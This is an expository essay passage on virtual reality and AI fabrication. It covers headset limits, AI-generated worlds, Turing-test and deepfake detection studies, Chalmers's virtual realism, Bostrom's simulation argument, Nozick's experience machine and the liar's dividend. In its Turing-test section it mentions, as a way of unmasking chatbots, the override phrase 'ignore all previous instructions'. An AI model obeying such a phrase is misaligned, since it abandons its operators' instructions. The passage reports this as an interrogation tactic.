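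Kurzweil's date for the nanobots has become less definite. In The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss*, he places them somewhere in that decade. The nearest existing devices are implants for people who have lost a sense. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve, which has about 30,000 fibres, through at most a couple of dozen electrodes. PRIMA, a retinal chip, let most participants in a trial published in 2025 read letters again. It has 378 pixels, while each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Both devices add signals where few or none were arriving. Kurzweil's system would also have to block signals from healthy senses and restore them on request.

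Dreams show that a virtual reality indistinguishable from physical reality is at least biologically possible. A sleeping brain can produce a vivid world with little help from the senses while blocking most commands to the muscles. Nobody knows how to make a brain produce a chosen world, or how to make two brains produce the same one.

### Four claims about a blurred boundary

People who say that technology is blurring the line between physical and virtual reality may be making any of four claims:

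- Sensory match: nothing a person sees, hears or feels gives away which is which.
- Undetectability: the person could not find out by investigating either.
- Mixing: physical and virtual things appear together in one scene.
- Equal treatment: other people, customs and laws give virtual events the same weight as physical ones.

Paul Milgram and Fumio Kishino's *A Taxonomy of Mixed Reality Visual Displays* (1994) gives the standard account of how physical and virtual scenes can be mixed. It places displays on a reality–virtuality continuum, with a wholly physical scene at one end, a wholly virtual one at the other, and mixed reality in between. Augmented reality adds virtual objects, such as arrows on a road, to a mostly physical scene. Augmented virtuality adds physical things, such as live video of the user's hands, to a mostly virtual scene.

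A display's place on the continuum depends on how much of the scene is virtual, not on how convincing it is. A cartoon dog and a lifelike one, each shown on a physical pavement, would be at the same point. In 2021, Richard Skarbez, Missie Smith and Mary Whitton argued that even a headset that fills the whole view falls short of the virtual end, because its wearer still feels gravity, hunger and the position of their limbs. Only a system that also controlled these internal senses, as Kurzweil's nanobots might, could reach that end.

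The four claims can be true or false independently, as these four cases show. A woman attends a meeting through a headset. On her way home, she wears glasses that add direction arrows and a virtual dog to the street. Later she takes a video call from what appears to be her manager but is an AI imitation. That night she has a dream that is perfect in every detail.

| Case | Sensory match | Undetectability | Mixing | Equal treatment |
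|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset meeting | No, with present headsets | No, she can take it off | Slight, since she feels the physical floor | Often, since agreements made there can bind |
| Augmented street | Perhaps, for a few objects | No, she can reach for the dog | Yes | Partly: she follows the arrows but need not feed the dog |
| Faked call | Yes, if it looks and sounds like an ordinary call | No, she can ring her manager back | No, the picture stays on its screen | No, her manager has agreed to nothing |
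| Perfect dream | Yes | Yes, since any test would be part of the dream | No | No, since nobody else was there |

People can treat a virtual interaction as equal to a physical one even when it has very little realism. In his SIGGRAPH talk, Kurzweil called the telephone a virtual reality for the ears and noted that nobody can escape an agreement by saying it was "just on the telephone". The agreement is binding because there is a person at each end. A faked video call may have a much better picture, but it has a real person at only one end.

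Nor does perfect realism guarantee equal treatment. According to The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, Kurzweil discusses using virtual reality to give people a fully immersive experience of Mount Everest. Even if every sensation were right, a mountaineering club would be unlikely to record an ascent. (Whether the virtual mountain is itself real is a separate question.)

### Feeling present while knowing better

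People often react to virtual events as if they were physical, but this need not mean that they cannot tell the difference. Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, attributes these reactions to two illusions. Place illusion is the sense of being in the place that the system shows. Plausibility is the sense that the events there are really happening. By definition, a person who has either illusion knows that it is an illusion.

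Place illusion depends on whether people can use their bodies to perceive in the normal way. If they turn their head, the view and sounds should change as they would in a physical room, and if they crouch, they should be able to see under a table. *A Separate Reality*, a 2022 update of the theory, gives the example of someone who leans towards an object and sees pixels, which breaks the illusion.

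Plausibility depends more on events. It helps if a virtual person looks back when the user looks at them, or smiles unprompted. If the scene imitates a situation the user knows well, it also has to fit what they know. Doctors who met virtual patients, for example, complained that they couldn't read the computer screen on their virtual desk.

One experiment recreated a 1983 concert by the rock band Dire Straits. Some of the 20 people in the pilot study noticed that the drummer was out of time, or that nobody in the audience was smoking, although people smoked in London theatres at the time. They could feel that they were in the hall while doubting what was happening in it. About half the participants had negative experiences that nobody had programmed. Some women thought men in the audience were staring at them and feared harassment, although the virtual men only glanced around at random.

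A virtual scene can be plausible without resembling the physical world. In a treatment for fear of heights, a whale swam between the buildings, and people accepted it without comment. The whale violated no expectations because people had none about that world, whereas the doctors had firm expectations about a desk.

People have these reactions even when they know the scene is virtual, because much of perception works independently of what they know. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards, even to someone who has just measured them. If a heavy-looking virtual cube falls towards people's feet, most jump back before they can reason that there is no cube. Slower reactions, such as the women's unease, need a further explanation. One possibility is that people interpret a glance or a crowd by habit, and do the same when the people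 they see are virtual.

People can react strongly to virtual reality even when the equipment is modest. In 2002, Michael Meehan and colleagues found that people's hearts beat faster at the edge of a virtual pit, although nobody would have mistaken the graphics of the time for reality. A strong reaction is therefore poor evidence that a virtual scene matches what the senses would receive from a real one, and no evidence that people can't tell the two apart.

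### Headsets and the limits of the senses

Sensory match is much harder than presence, even for sight alone. Engineers measure a headset's sharpness in pixels per degree of view. Normal eyesight corresponds to about 60, and in 2025 Maliha Ashraf and colleagues measured an average limit of 94 for black-and-white detail at the centre of vision. Meta's Quest 3, released in 2023, has about 25, and Apple's Vision Pro has about 34. Both show a view roughly 100 to 110 degrees wide, while human eyes together take in about 200.

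Two prototypes that Meta showed in 2025 illustrate how hard it is to combine sharpness with a wide view. One reached 90 pixels per degree, close to the limit of what the eye can resolve, but its view was only 33 degrees wide. The other covered 180 degrees, nearly the whole visual field, at about 30 pixels per degree. Tripling its sharpness to match the first would take nine times as many pixels. Eye tracking helps because people see fine detail only in the few degrees they are looking at, so the computer can draw the rest more coarsely.

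Most headsets also have a fixed focus. When people look at a nearby object, their eyes turn inwards and the lenses inside them adjust to its distance. A headset can make the eyes turn inwards for a nearby virtual cup, but their lenses must stay focused on a screen that appears to be a metre or more away.

Motion sickness has a different cause. When a virtual car accelerates, the user sees movement, but the balance organs in the inner ear detect none. A sharper picture does not remove this conflict and may strengthen it by making the movement more convincing. In a 2020 review of headset experiments, Dimitrios Saredakis and colleagues found that, on average, about 16 per cent of participants dropped out. People have much less trouble when they walk around a room and the view changes to match their steps, because they see the same movement that their inner ears detect.

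Touch is further behind. The palm side of one hand has about 17,000 nerve fibres for touch, whereas HaptX's G1, one of the most elaborate gloves on sale, presses on the hand at 135 points. Gloves can stop fingers from passing through a virtual ball, but they can't hold up someone who leans on a virtual table. Taste can hardly be simulated. Kurzweil remarked in the interview *Ray Kurzweil* that sitting in a virtual café might be frustrating if one couldn't eat.

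Better headsets could solve most of the problems with sight and nearly all of those with sound, but they are unlikely to solve those with balance, weight and taste, because a device worn on the head or hands doesn't move the rest of the body. The main attraction of Kurzweil's proposal to intervene in the nerves is that it would avoid this limit, but it depends on technology that barely exists.

### Worlds that AI generates

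A virtual world also needs content. Game developers traditionally build a three-dimensional model of every place a player can visit, and the computer draws it from the player's position. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description without such a model. It produces each frame from the earlier frames and the user's movements, so a person can walk through a scene that nobody designed.

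DeepMind's Genie 3 produced 24 frames a second at 1,280 by 720 pixels. Filling both screens of a Vision Pro at 90 frames a second would take more than 90 times as many pixels per second. DeepMind said that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes and that its visual memory went back about a minute. The company also said that the system allowed only a narrow range of actions, had trouble with several characters interacting, and could not reproduce real places accurately.

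Genie 3's short memory is its biggest obstacle to being undetectable. A visitor could scratch a wall, walk away and come back ten minutes later to see whether the mark was still there. A stored scene passes this test. Marble, which World Labs released in November 2025, generates three-dimensional scenes that users can save and revisit, but little happens in them. An undetectable world would need both the permanence of a stored scene and Genie 3's ability to respond. It would also need much finer detail, since a visitor might look at the scratch through a magnifying glass.

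### Telling AI conversation from human conversation

In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that by 2030 people in virtual reality would meet AI characters as convincing as humans. AI may already be that convincing in typed conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people play a total of 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Guessing would be right half the time.

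Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang, far more often than if they had been guessing. Without those instructions, they picked it in 36 per cent. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent, so most of them were not answering at random.

This design is more demanding than the one in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where each judge talked to only one partner. Those judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, but they identified actual humans as human only 67 per cent of the time. Judges who can compare the two directly don't have to guess how people behave in such chats.

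The 2025 result still depends on how the interrogators questioned their partners. The typical game had eight messages, and most interrogators made small talk. Those who said something bizarre, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were most often right about whether the partner was human, but few tried either tactic. The experiment tested ordinary people in short chats, so a trained interrogator with an hour might do much better.

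Later experiments have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish because a less common language and culture were expected to expose the AI.

It did not. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate ability to tell the two apart. People did better in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where 17 participants classified the others as human or AI with 72 per cent accuracy. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who only read group discussions identified the human ones 61 per cent of the time. They did little better than chance once a discussion reached 16 posts, perhaps because they lost concentration.

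Spoken conversation was harder to fake, at least until early 2026. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested AI systems that listen and answer aloud, and none passed. Listeners judged up to 87 per cent of genuine English dialogues to be human. They could still recognise synthetic speech when the script closely resembled a real conversation. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the least familiar, so people may get better at telling them apart with practice. Jones and Bergen found no such consistent advantage for typed chat.

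### Faces, voices and video

Recordings and still images give people less information than a conversation, because nobody can question them. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people on AI-generated faces, including "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces. Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) played people 80 voices, half of them synthetic, including some clones of particular speakers. For video, the broadest evidence is a 2024 analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, who combined 56 papers on fakes of all kinds. In every row of the table, guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

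| Material | Who judged it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated faces | People with ordinary ability | 31% |
| AI-generated faces | Super-recognisers | 41% |
| AI-generated faces | People with ordinary ability, after five minutes' training | 51% |
| AI-generated faces | Super-recognisers, after the same training | 64% |
| Cloned voices | General listeners | 42% |
| Recordings of human voices | The same listeners | 62% |
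| Video | Participants in the combined studies | 57% |

Scores well below 50 per cent mean that viewers took the synthetic faces for real ones more often than not, rather than simply guessing. This is probably because synthetic faces tend to be unusually regular and people expect mistakes to look odd. Training helped because viewers learned to look for flaws such as badly drawn hairlines and the wrong number of teeth, but this advice goes out of date when the next generator stops making those mistakes. The video figure comes from older fakes, so people may well do worse with current ones.

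The voice-cloning results are consistent with those for spoken conversation, because a clone only has to sound right for one recorded sentence, while a conversational system must also pause, interrupt and react at the right moments.

### A fake clip and a fake world

None of these experiments tested whether people could tell which world they were in. A woman who watches a fake video in her kitchen and believes it still knows she is in her kitchen. The video only has to match another video on the same screen, not what she would see through a window, and it has no effect on her balance or the chair beneath her.

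A fake world also has to remain convincing for much longer. If a visitor has a 1 per cent chance of noticing an error in any minute, independently of other minutes, the chance of noticing nothing is 90 per cent over ten minutes but only 0.8 per cent over eight hours. Visitors who stopped paying attention, as the readers of long discussions may have done, would notice fewer errors, but suspicious visitors could look for them.

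A convincing fake world would be harder to expose than a fake video. Someone who doubts a video can call the person in it or look for another recording. If a system controlled all her senses, those calls and recordings, and any friends she consulted, would reach her through the same system, which could fake them too.

In Kurzweil's account, people enter virtual reality by choice. Even if every sensation were perfect, they would remember entering and know where they were, unless the system also made them forget. Dreams are full of errors, but dreamers mostly fail to notice them because sleep weakens the memory and judgement they would need to check. A system that could interfere with those faculties would not need flawless graphics to make a virtual world undetectable.

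## Whether virtual things are real and a life among them is worth living

Most philosophers who have written about virtual worlds think a virtual kitten would not be real, even if someone could not tell it from a physical one. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) defends the opposite view, virtual realism, which holds that virtual objects exist, that events in virtual worlds really happen, and that people who perceive them need not be under an illusion. In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) makes the case at book length and argues that people could live good lives in virtual worlds.

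Champagne (2024) objects that the difference between virtual and real remains even if a person cannot detect it at the time. This is true, but virtual realism doesn't depend on realistic graphics. Chalmers applies it to current headsets and even to games on flat screens. He accepts that virtual and physical things differ but thinks both are real.

### Objects made of data

The paper, which also appeared in French as *Le virtuel et le réel*, identifies virtual objects with digital ones. A virtual kitten is a data structure, an organised set of values that a computer stores and updates. Some values give its position, others its size and colour. When a user's virtual hand strokes the kitten, one data structure changes another. Chalmers argues as follows:

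- Virtual objects affect one another and the people who use them.
- Data structures, and nothing else, really have these effects.
- Virtual objects are therefore data structures.

Someone who considers virtual objects fictional will reject the first premise. Gandalf, the wizard in Tolkien's novels, fights monsters only in the story, and the book, not Gandalf, affects the reader. Chalmers admits that his argument is not decisive. He adds that players with different headsets see the same dragon because one data structure causes all the images, just as people watching different televisions see the same actor because one actor causes all the pictures.

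*Virtual Properties* discusses the difficulty that a virtual apple looks red, but data on a server have no colour. Chalmers answers that the apple is "virtually red" rather than red in the ordinary sense. Something is virtually red if it causes experiences of red under the normal conditions for virtual reality, such as wearing a headset. The data structure causes those experiences, so it is virtually red too.

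In *Reality+*, Chalmers distinguishes five things that people may mean when they call something real. The table applies them to the kitten.

| Criterion | Question | Virtual kitten |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does it exist? | Yes, as a data structure |
| Causal power | Does it make a difference to anything? | Yes, it can make a user laugh |
| Independence from minds | Is it there when nobody is thinking about it? | Yes, if the server keeps running |
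| Freedom from illusion | Is it roughly as it seems? | Yes, to a user who sees it as virtual |
| Genuineness | Is it really a kitten? | No |

Chalmers therefore concedes that a virtual object is not always a genuine instance of what it resembles, and that people who mistake the kitten for a physical animal are under an illusion.

Chalmers compares experienced users of virtual reality to a driver looking in a rear-view mirror. The cars in the mirror seem to be behind the driver, not ahead, because the driver understands mirrors and is used to acting on what they show. Chalmers thinks practised users likewise come to see virtual objects as virtual objects in a space of their own. On this view, Slater is wrong to define the sense of being in a virtual place as an illusion.

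Chalmers's own experience counts partly against him. Although he has used headsets a great deal, he was terrified when he stood on a virtual plank across a canyon. As with the virtual pit, fear is weak evidence of what a person takes the scene to be, but it suggests that practice changes perception less in virtual reality than with mirrors.

### Money, a conversation, a kitten and a murder

The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey takes a middle position between realism and fictionalism about virtual things. He holds that a virtual version of something is genuine if, and only if, things of that kind exist by collective agreement, as money, property and contracts do. On this view, virtual money can be genuine money because people can agree to accept a number in a database as payment, but a virtual apple is never an apple, since no agreement can make it edible.

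Chalmers accepts most of this but thinks Brey's rule excludes too much. Calculators and boredom don't exist by agreement, yet a virtual calculator really calculates, and someone who is bored in a virtual world is really bored. Chalmers's own rule is that a virtual thing is genuine if belonging to its kind depends only on the minds involved and on how its parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of.

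Virtual money passes both tests when people accept it. Users of Second Life, a virtual world that opened in 2003, can exchange its Linden dollars for US dollars. Courts have treated other virtual goods as property. In 2012 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld a teenager's conviction for theft after he and a friend had violently forced another boy to hand over an amulet and a mask in the online game RuneScape. The boy owned the amulet even though it was not a genuine piece of jewellery.

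A conversation in Second Life is also genuine, because two people really exchange thoughts, even if they are thousands of kilometres apart. A virtual library can be genuine too, since what matters is that people can find and read what it holds. A virtual kitten is not a genuine kitten, because kittens are living animals with a particular biology.

Destroying another player's avatar, the figure that represents them in a virtual world, is not murder, because nobody dies and the player can usually return in a new one. The attack may still cause distress, and Chalmers writes that suffering in virtual reality is just as real as suffering elsewhere. *Reality+* argues that a conscious simulated person with no other body could matter morally as much as a human being, in which case deleting them could be murder.

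### Virtual objects as props

Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman (2019), in *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?*, reject both a weak and a strong form of Chalmers's realism. They argue that virtual objects are fictional, drawing on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In one of Walton's examples, children playing in a wood agree that every tree stump is a bear. The stumps are props, real objects that determine what the children should imagine. A stump behind a bush is a bear in the game even before anyone finds it.

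The theory therefore explains how players can discover things in a fiction. A dragon can be waiting behind a virtual hill before any player gets there, because the data that serve as its prop are already on the server. The data are real, but the dragon is no more real than the bear. A fictionalist can explain the RuneScape theft similarly, since the boy lost control of a real prop that he valued.

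Chalmers replies that games are a misleading model. Someone who plays Gandalf in a park takes part in a fiction, but the player's body and gestures are real, and Chalmers thinks an avatar's movements are real too. Many people also use virtual worlds to meet friends or colleagues, without playing a role. A fictionalist could say that these people still imagine themselves in the same room. Chalmers thinks they don't need to imagine it, because their avatars really are a few virtual metres apart in a virtual room.

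Two other critics doubt that Chalmers has gained much by calling virtual objects real. Beisbart, in *Virtual Realism*, argues that Chalmers reaches realism too easily because he never properly specifies what virtual objects are, which leaves his view close to fictionalism. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality: Fictional all the Way Down*, points out that designers never copy every feature of the original. A virtual calculator can add, for example, but nobody can use it as a paperweight. Chalmers clarifies what he means by digital objects and data structures in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), a reply to seven commentaries.

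Beisbart is largely right that the two sides are close. Both can accept that the data exist and affect people, and that no kitten is present. They disagree about whether "the virtual kitten" names the data or an imaginary animal that the data help people picture. For most practical purposes, it matters more whether a particular payment, promise or injury is genuine, and that varies from case to case.

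### The simulation argument

The limiting case is a virtual world that people have never left. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered civilisations advanced enough to run "ancestor simulations", which would reproduce the mental lives of people from an earlier period in enough detail to make the simulated people conscious. He argued that at least one of three claims is true:

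- Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach that stage.
- Almost none of those that reach it run ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the advanced stage, q the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. If a simulation contains as many people as an unsimulated history, the share of people who are simulated is

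pqN / (pqN + 1).

The 1 stands for an unsimulated history, and pqN is the average number of simulated histories for each unsimulated one. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred runs ancestor simulations, so pq is 0.01, and each of these runs 1,000. There are then ten simulated histories for every unsimulated one, so 10/11 of observers with human-type experiences, or about 91 per cent, are simulated. The result depends heavily on both pq and N.

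| Civilisations that run simulations | Simulations run by each | Share of observers who are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 99.9% |

Bostrom thought that N could be enormous. He estimated that simulating the brains of everyone in history would take at most about 10<sup>36</sup> calculations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could do a million times that many in a second. He suggested dividing one's confidence roughly equally among the three claims, and did not conclude that we are simulated.

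One objection is that simulated people might not be conscious, in which case anyone who is conscious is not simulated. Bostrom assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Searle and others deny. Simulators might also have moral reasons not to create conscious people who would suffer as people have throughout history. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, calls such possibilities "sim blockers", along with extinction, lack of interest and the cost of computing. He argues only that if there are no sim blockers, we are probably simulated. Since he thinks nobody can know that sim blockers exist, he concludes that nobody can know we are not simulated.

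Bostrom himself found a gap in the formula, and he and Marcin Kulczycki tried to close it in 2011. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had, on average, as many people in their early history as those that do not. If those without simulations had ten times as many, the share of simulated people in the worked example would fall from 91 per cent to about 50 per cent. The assumption matters less when N is very large, unless the difference in population is also very large.

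Even if 91 per cent of observers were simulated, it might not follow that each of us should be 91 per cent confident of being simulated. Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that simulated and unsimulated people may have different evidence, even if neither can tell, because only the unsimulated person sees a tree. But someone unsure whether they are simulated cannot use this difference to find out.

Bostrom's argument may also seem to undermine itself, but it still works if it is stated conditionally. Our estimates of what computers can do come from the physics we observe, and if we are simulated, the simulators may live under different laws. If we are not simulated, our physics is probably a fair guide to what advanced civilisations can do, so the three alternatives still apply.

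### Whether a simulated world would be unreal

Chalmers accepts that nobody can know they are outside a simulation, but he denies that the things in one would be unreal. If they were unreal, nobody could know that anything around them is real.

His argument starts from the way physicists identify objects by what they do. Photons, for example, carry light and knock electrons out of metals. In a complete simulation, digital entities would do everything photons do, so on his view they would be photons. People would have discovered something surprising about what photons are made of, but they would not have discovered that photons don't exist. Similarly, physicists did not conclude that tables don't exist when they found that a solid table is mostly empty space.

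This also explains why the answer differs between a headset and a lifelong simulation. People who grew up with physical kittens use the word "kitten" for animals of that kind, so a virtual kitten is not one. People who had spent their whole lives in a simulation would have learned the word from digital kittens, so those would be genuine kittens. Chalmers thinks everyday objects in such a world would meet all five of his criteria. Someone kidnapped into a simulation last night would still mean physical kittens by "kitten" and would be mistaken about what was in front of them.

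Chalmers's argument is fairly persuasive about photons but less so about space. Many people feel that a metre is more than whatever plays a certain role in causes and experiences. Alyssa Ney and Eric Schwitzgebel discuss his view of space in their commentaries, and he defends it in his reply. He accepts that this intuition about space would be false in a simulation, but argues that modern physics has already shown it to be false. His argument also does not show that other people are conscious. If a simulator had given a mind to only one inhabitant, that person's friendships would not be real, even though their table would be.

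### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the usual starting point for discussing whether a virtual life is worth living. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted by stimulating their brains. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. He asked whether anyone should plug in for life, with all their experiences programmed in advance.

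He thought not, for three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone floating in a tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If he is right, more matters to us than how a life feels from the inside.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, run by David Bourget and Chalmers, 77 per cent of respondents said they would not enter the experience machine and 13 per cent said they would. But people may refuse partly because they prefer whatever life they already have, a preference psychologists call status quo bias.

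Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their life was a simulation and being offered the chance to leave it. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. They split about evenly both when he told them nothing about their life outside and when he told them that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

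In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias more completely. His participants chose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither option preserved the status quo. Fifty-five per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent of people given a version of Nozick's original scenario.

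These experiments are good evidence that familiarity affects the usual answer, but they don't show that people are indifferent to reality. About half of De Brigard's students were willing to leave everything they knew for a life they had heard nothing about, and many of Weijers's participants still rejected the machine on the stranger's behalf, although the machine offered the more pleasant life. The experiments also record only what people choose, which may differ from what would be good for them.

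### Living in a shared virtual world

Nozick's machine differs from most virtual worlds in three ways that bear on his objections. Its user is alone, follows a programme and doesn't know they are in a machine. In a virtual world like Second Life, users meet other people, make their own choices and know the world is virtual.

Writing a novel illustrates the difference. In Nozick's machine, the programmers decide what the user will seem to write, and nobody else can read it. In a shared virtual world, the author chooses every sentence, and other people can read the book, which may be good or bad. Similarly, the machine gives the user only the feeling of having comforted a friend, while a shared world includes a real friend who may feel better. People there can also show courage or generosity, since their choices affect others.

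Nozick wrote in a 2000 Forbes article, which Chalmers quotes, that a virtual reality would not become "truly real" even if everyone were plugged into the same one, and that the rest of us would probably find it deeply disturbing if people chose to spend most of their lives there. His objection about contact with a deeper reality still applies. But many people live in cities where almost everything they see is artificial, and few would call their lives meaningless for that reason.

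Chalmers makes a similar comparison with terraforming, the engineering of planets to make them habitable. He imagines future settlers who move to planets built to their own design. He argues that their lives would be about as valuable as ours, and that life in a sufficiently rich virtual world would be about as valuable as theirs. The comparison is a good answer to worries about artificial surroundings and short histories. It is weaker where virtual life lacks eating, birth and death, which the settlers would still have.

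Current virtual bodies cannot properly eat, drink, exercise or have sex, so users depend on their physical bodies for these. Chalmers expects better technology to overcome such limits, but he finds birth and death harder to replace. Simulated people and people who had uploaded their minds might be born and die within their virtual world, but a headset user still dies in physical reality. Nature is also hard to replace, because a virtual forest can be beautiful but did not grow over centuries without anyone planning it. Someone who values wild places partly for that reason would lose something that better graphics could not restore.

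A virtual world also depends on whoever runs it. When *Epoché Magazine* raised the problem of corporate control in its interview with Chalmers, *The Near and Far Out* (2022), he answered that he was writing about what virtual reality could be in principle. The interview took place in Altspace, Microsoft's social virtual world, where Chalmers had also met fellow philosophers during the pandemic. Microsoft closed Altspace in March 2023, and its users lost places where they had met for years.

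Chalmers compares moving to a virtual world with emigrating. Emigrants also live under rules they did not make, and their new country may treat them badly. But the operator of a virtual world has powers that no government has, such as deleting the ground users stand on or changing how their hands work. Users could reduce the danger by running the world on their own computers, or by keeping copies that another operator could restart. They would be much less able to protect themselves if they had given up any life outside the virtual world.

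## Evidence, trust and shared reality when fabrication is hard to detect

People learn from others that a war has begun, that a bank is safe or that a video is genuine. In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann explain how a society comes to share a picture of the world. People develop habits, the habits become institutions such as offices and railways, and the next generation learns these institutions as facts. Everyday talk then maintains the shared picture. When a man leaves for the station and his wife tells him to have a good day at the office, the exchange implicitly confirms that trains run and that the office exists.

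Berger and Luckmann described what a society treats as knowledge and left open whether it is true. The sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas had written in 1928 that if people define situations as real, they are real in their consequences, a claim now called the Thomas theorem. A sound bank can fail, for example, because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. But belief doesn't change everything. A cracked bridge may collapse even if all the drivers crossing it believe it is safe.

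The French theorist Jean Baudrillard went further in *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). He argued that images can go from reflecting reality to distorting it, then to hiding the fact that no reality lies behind them, until they have no connection with reality at all. A simulation can then displace what it copied. He gave the example of the painted cave at Lascaux in France, which closed to the public in 1963. Visitors see a replica nearby, and Baudrillard held that the copy made the original artificial too.

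If a copy had displaced its original, people would keep following the copy when the original contradicted it, and nothing would correct them. Lascaux is evidence against displacement, because conservators still protect the cave and anyone comparing it with the replica would treat a difference as a mistake in the replica. Baudrillard's claim is more plausible for things that consist largely of belief, such as a politician's public image. Even then, a scandal can destroy the image if the public accepts the evidence.

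### Recordings as a check on testimony

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Rini (2020) argues that recordings keep people honest about public events in two ways. First, they expose false statements. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. He resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Second, recordings discourage false statements, because anyone who describes a public event knows that someone may have filmed it. Rini thinks the second effect matters more, though she does not measure it.

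Deepfakes, recordings fabricated with machine learning, could weaken both effects even if they fooled nobody. After a few public disputes over whether a damaging tape was genuine, anyone caught on tape could call the recording fake. In late 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents called the video a deepfake. It was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup, as the Thomas theorem would suggest.

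Rini's argument depends on recordings being different in kind from testimony. A painter can add a tower to a landscape, so viewers have to trust the painter. A camera records whatever is in front of it, including things the photographer never noticed, so looking at a photograph is closer to seeing the scene. If viewers had to trust whoever made a recording, it would become testimony and could no longer serve as an independent check.

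People have altered photographs for well over a century without such a collapse. Rini's best answer is that video has protected photographs, because people who doubt a picture can ask for footage. She also points out that machine learning could produce new fakes on demand. In 2016, a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager had grabbed her arm, and other reporters supported her account by finding two videos taken from different angles. A second video would prove much less if anyone could fabricate one overnight.

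### Trust as a social practice

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that trust in recordings has always depended on other people. He treats cameras as instruments, like thermometers. Someone reading a thermometer need not trust any particular person, but relies on people in general to make and maintain thermometers properly. Viewers similarly rely on photographers and editors in general to follow rules and punish those who break them.

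Faked photographs were common long before computers. William Mumler sold portraits with apparent ghosts, made by exposing the same plate more than once. In 1869 the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph after that. In 1871 Eugène Appert combined street scenes, posed actors and the heads of real people into pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune. American newspapers often altered photographs in the 1880s. Trust improved because photojournalists came to treat faking as a disgrace, rather than because of better detection.

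On this view, deepfakes make an already imperfect practice less reliable, but the change is one of degree. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) also describes a change of degree, in which videos carry less information than before, though the loss can still be large. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a minister took a bribe, and a 50 per cent chance that a video of it would appear if she did. How strongly a video incriminates her then depends on how likely a fake would be if she were innocent.

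| Chance that a fake video would appear if she were innocent | Chance that she is guilty, given a video |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 93% |
| 10% | 56% |

The decline is gradual, as Habgood-Coote argues, but in the last row the video settles almost nothing, which is what Rini fears.

Habgood-Coote's history is good evidence that societies can restore trust by changing their customs. It is less reassuring about whether they can do so quickly, or whether new customs would restrain people outside a profession. A newspaper could dismiss a photographer who faked pictures, but someone who posts fakes anonymously doesn't face that penalty. Habgood-Coote also pointed out that most deepfakes were clumsy and that good ones took skill. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise thought the technology was poorly suited to producing believable political misinformation.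 These were reasonable judgements at the time, but people now often mistake AI-generated faces and voices for real ones.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people gain as the public learns that recordings can be fabricated. They can more easily dismiss a real recording as fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real report of an embarrassing statement by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, and others saw an invented statement calling the story false. One version of this statement emphasised how hard it is to know what is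 true, and another blamed political opponents. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| Politician's claim | After a written report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.17 | No clear gain |
| Opponents are behind the story | +0.21 | No clear gain in 2021, +0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who read a report and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw either claim, 32 to 34 per cent said so. Even supporters of the opposing party became less hostile.

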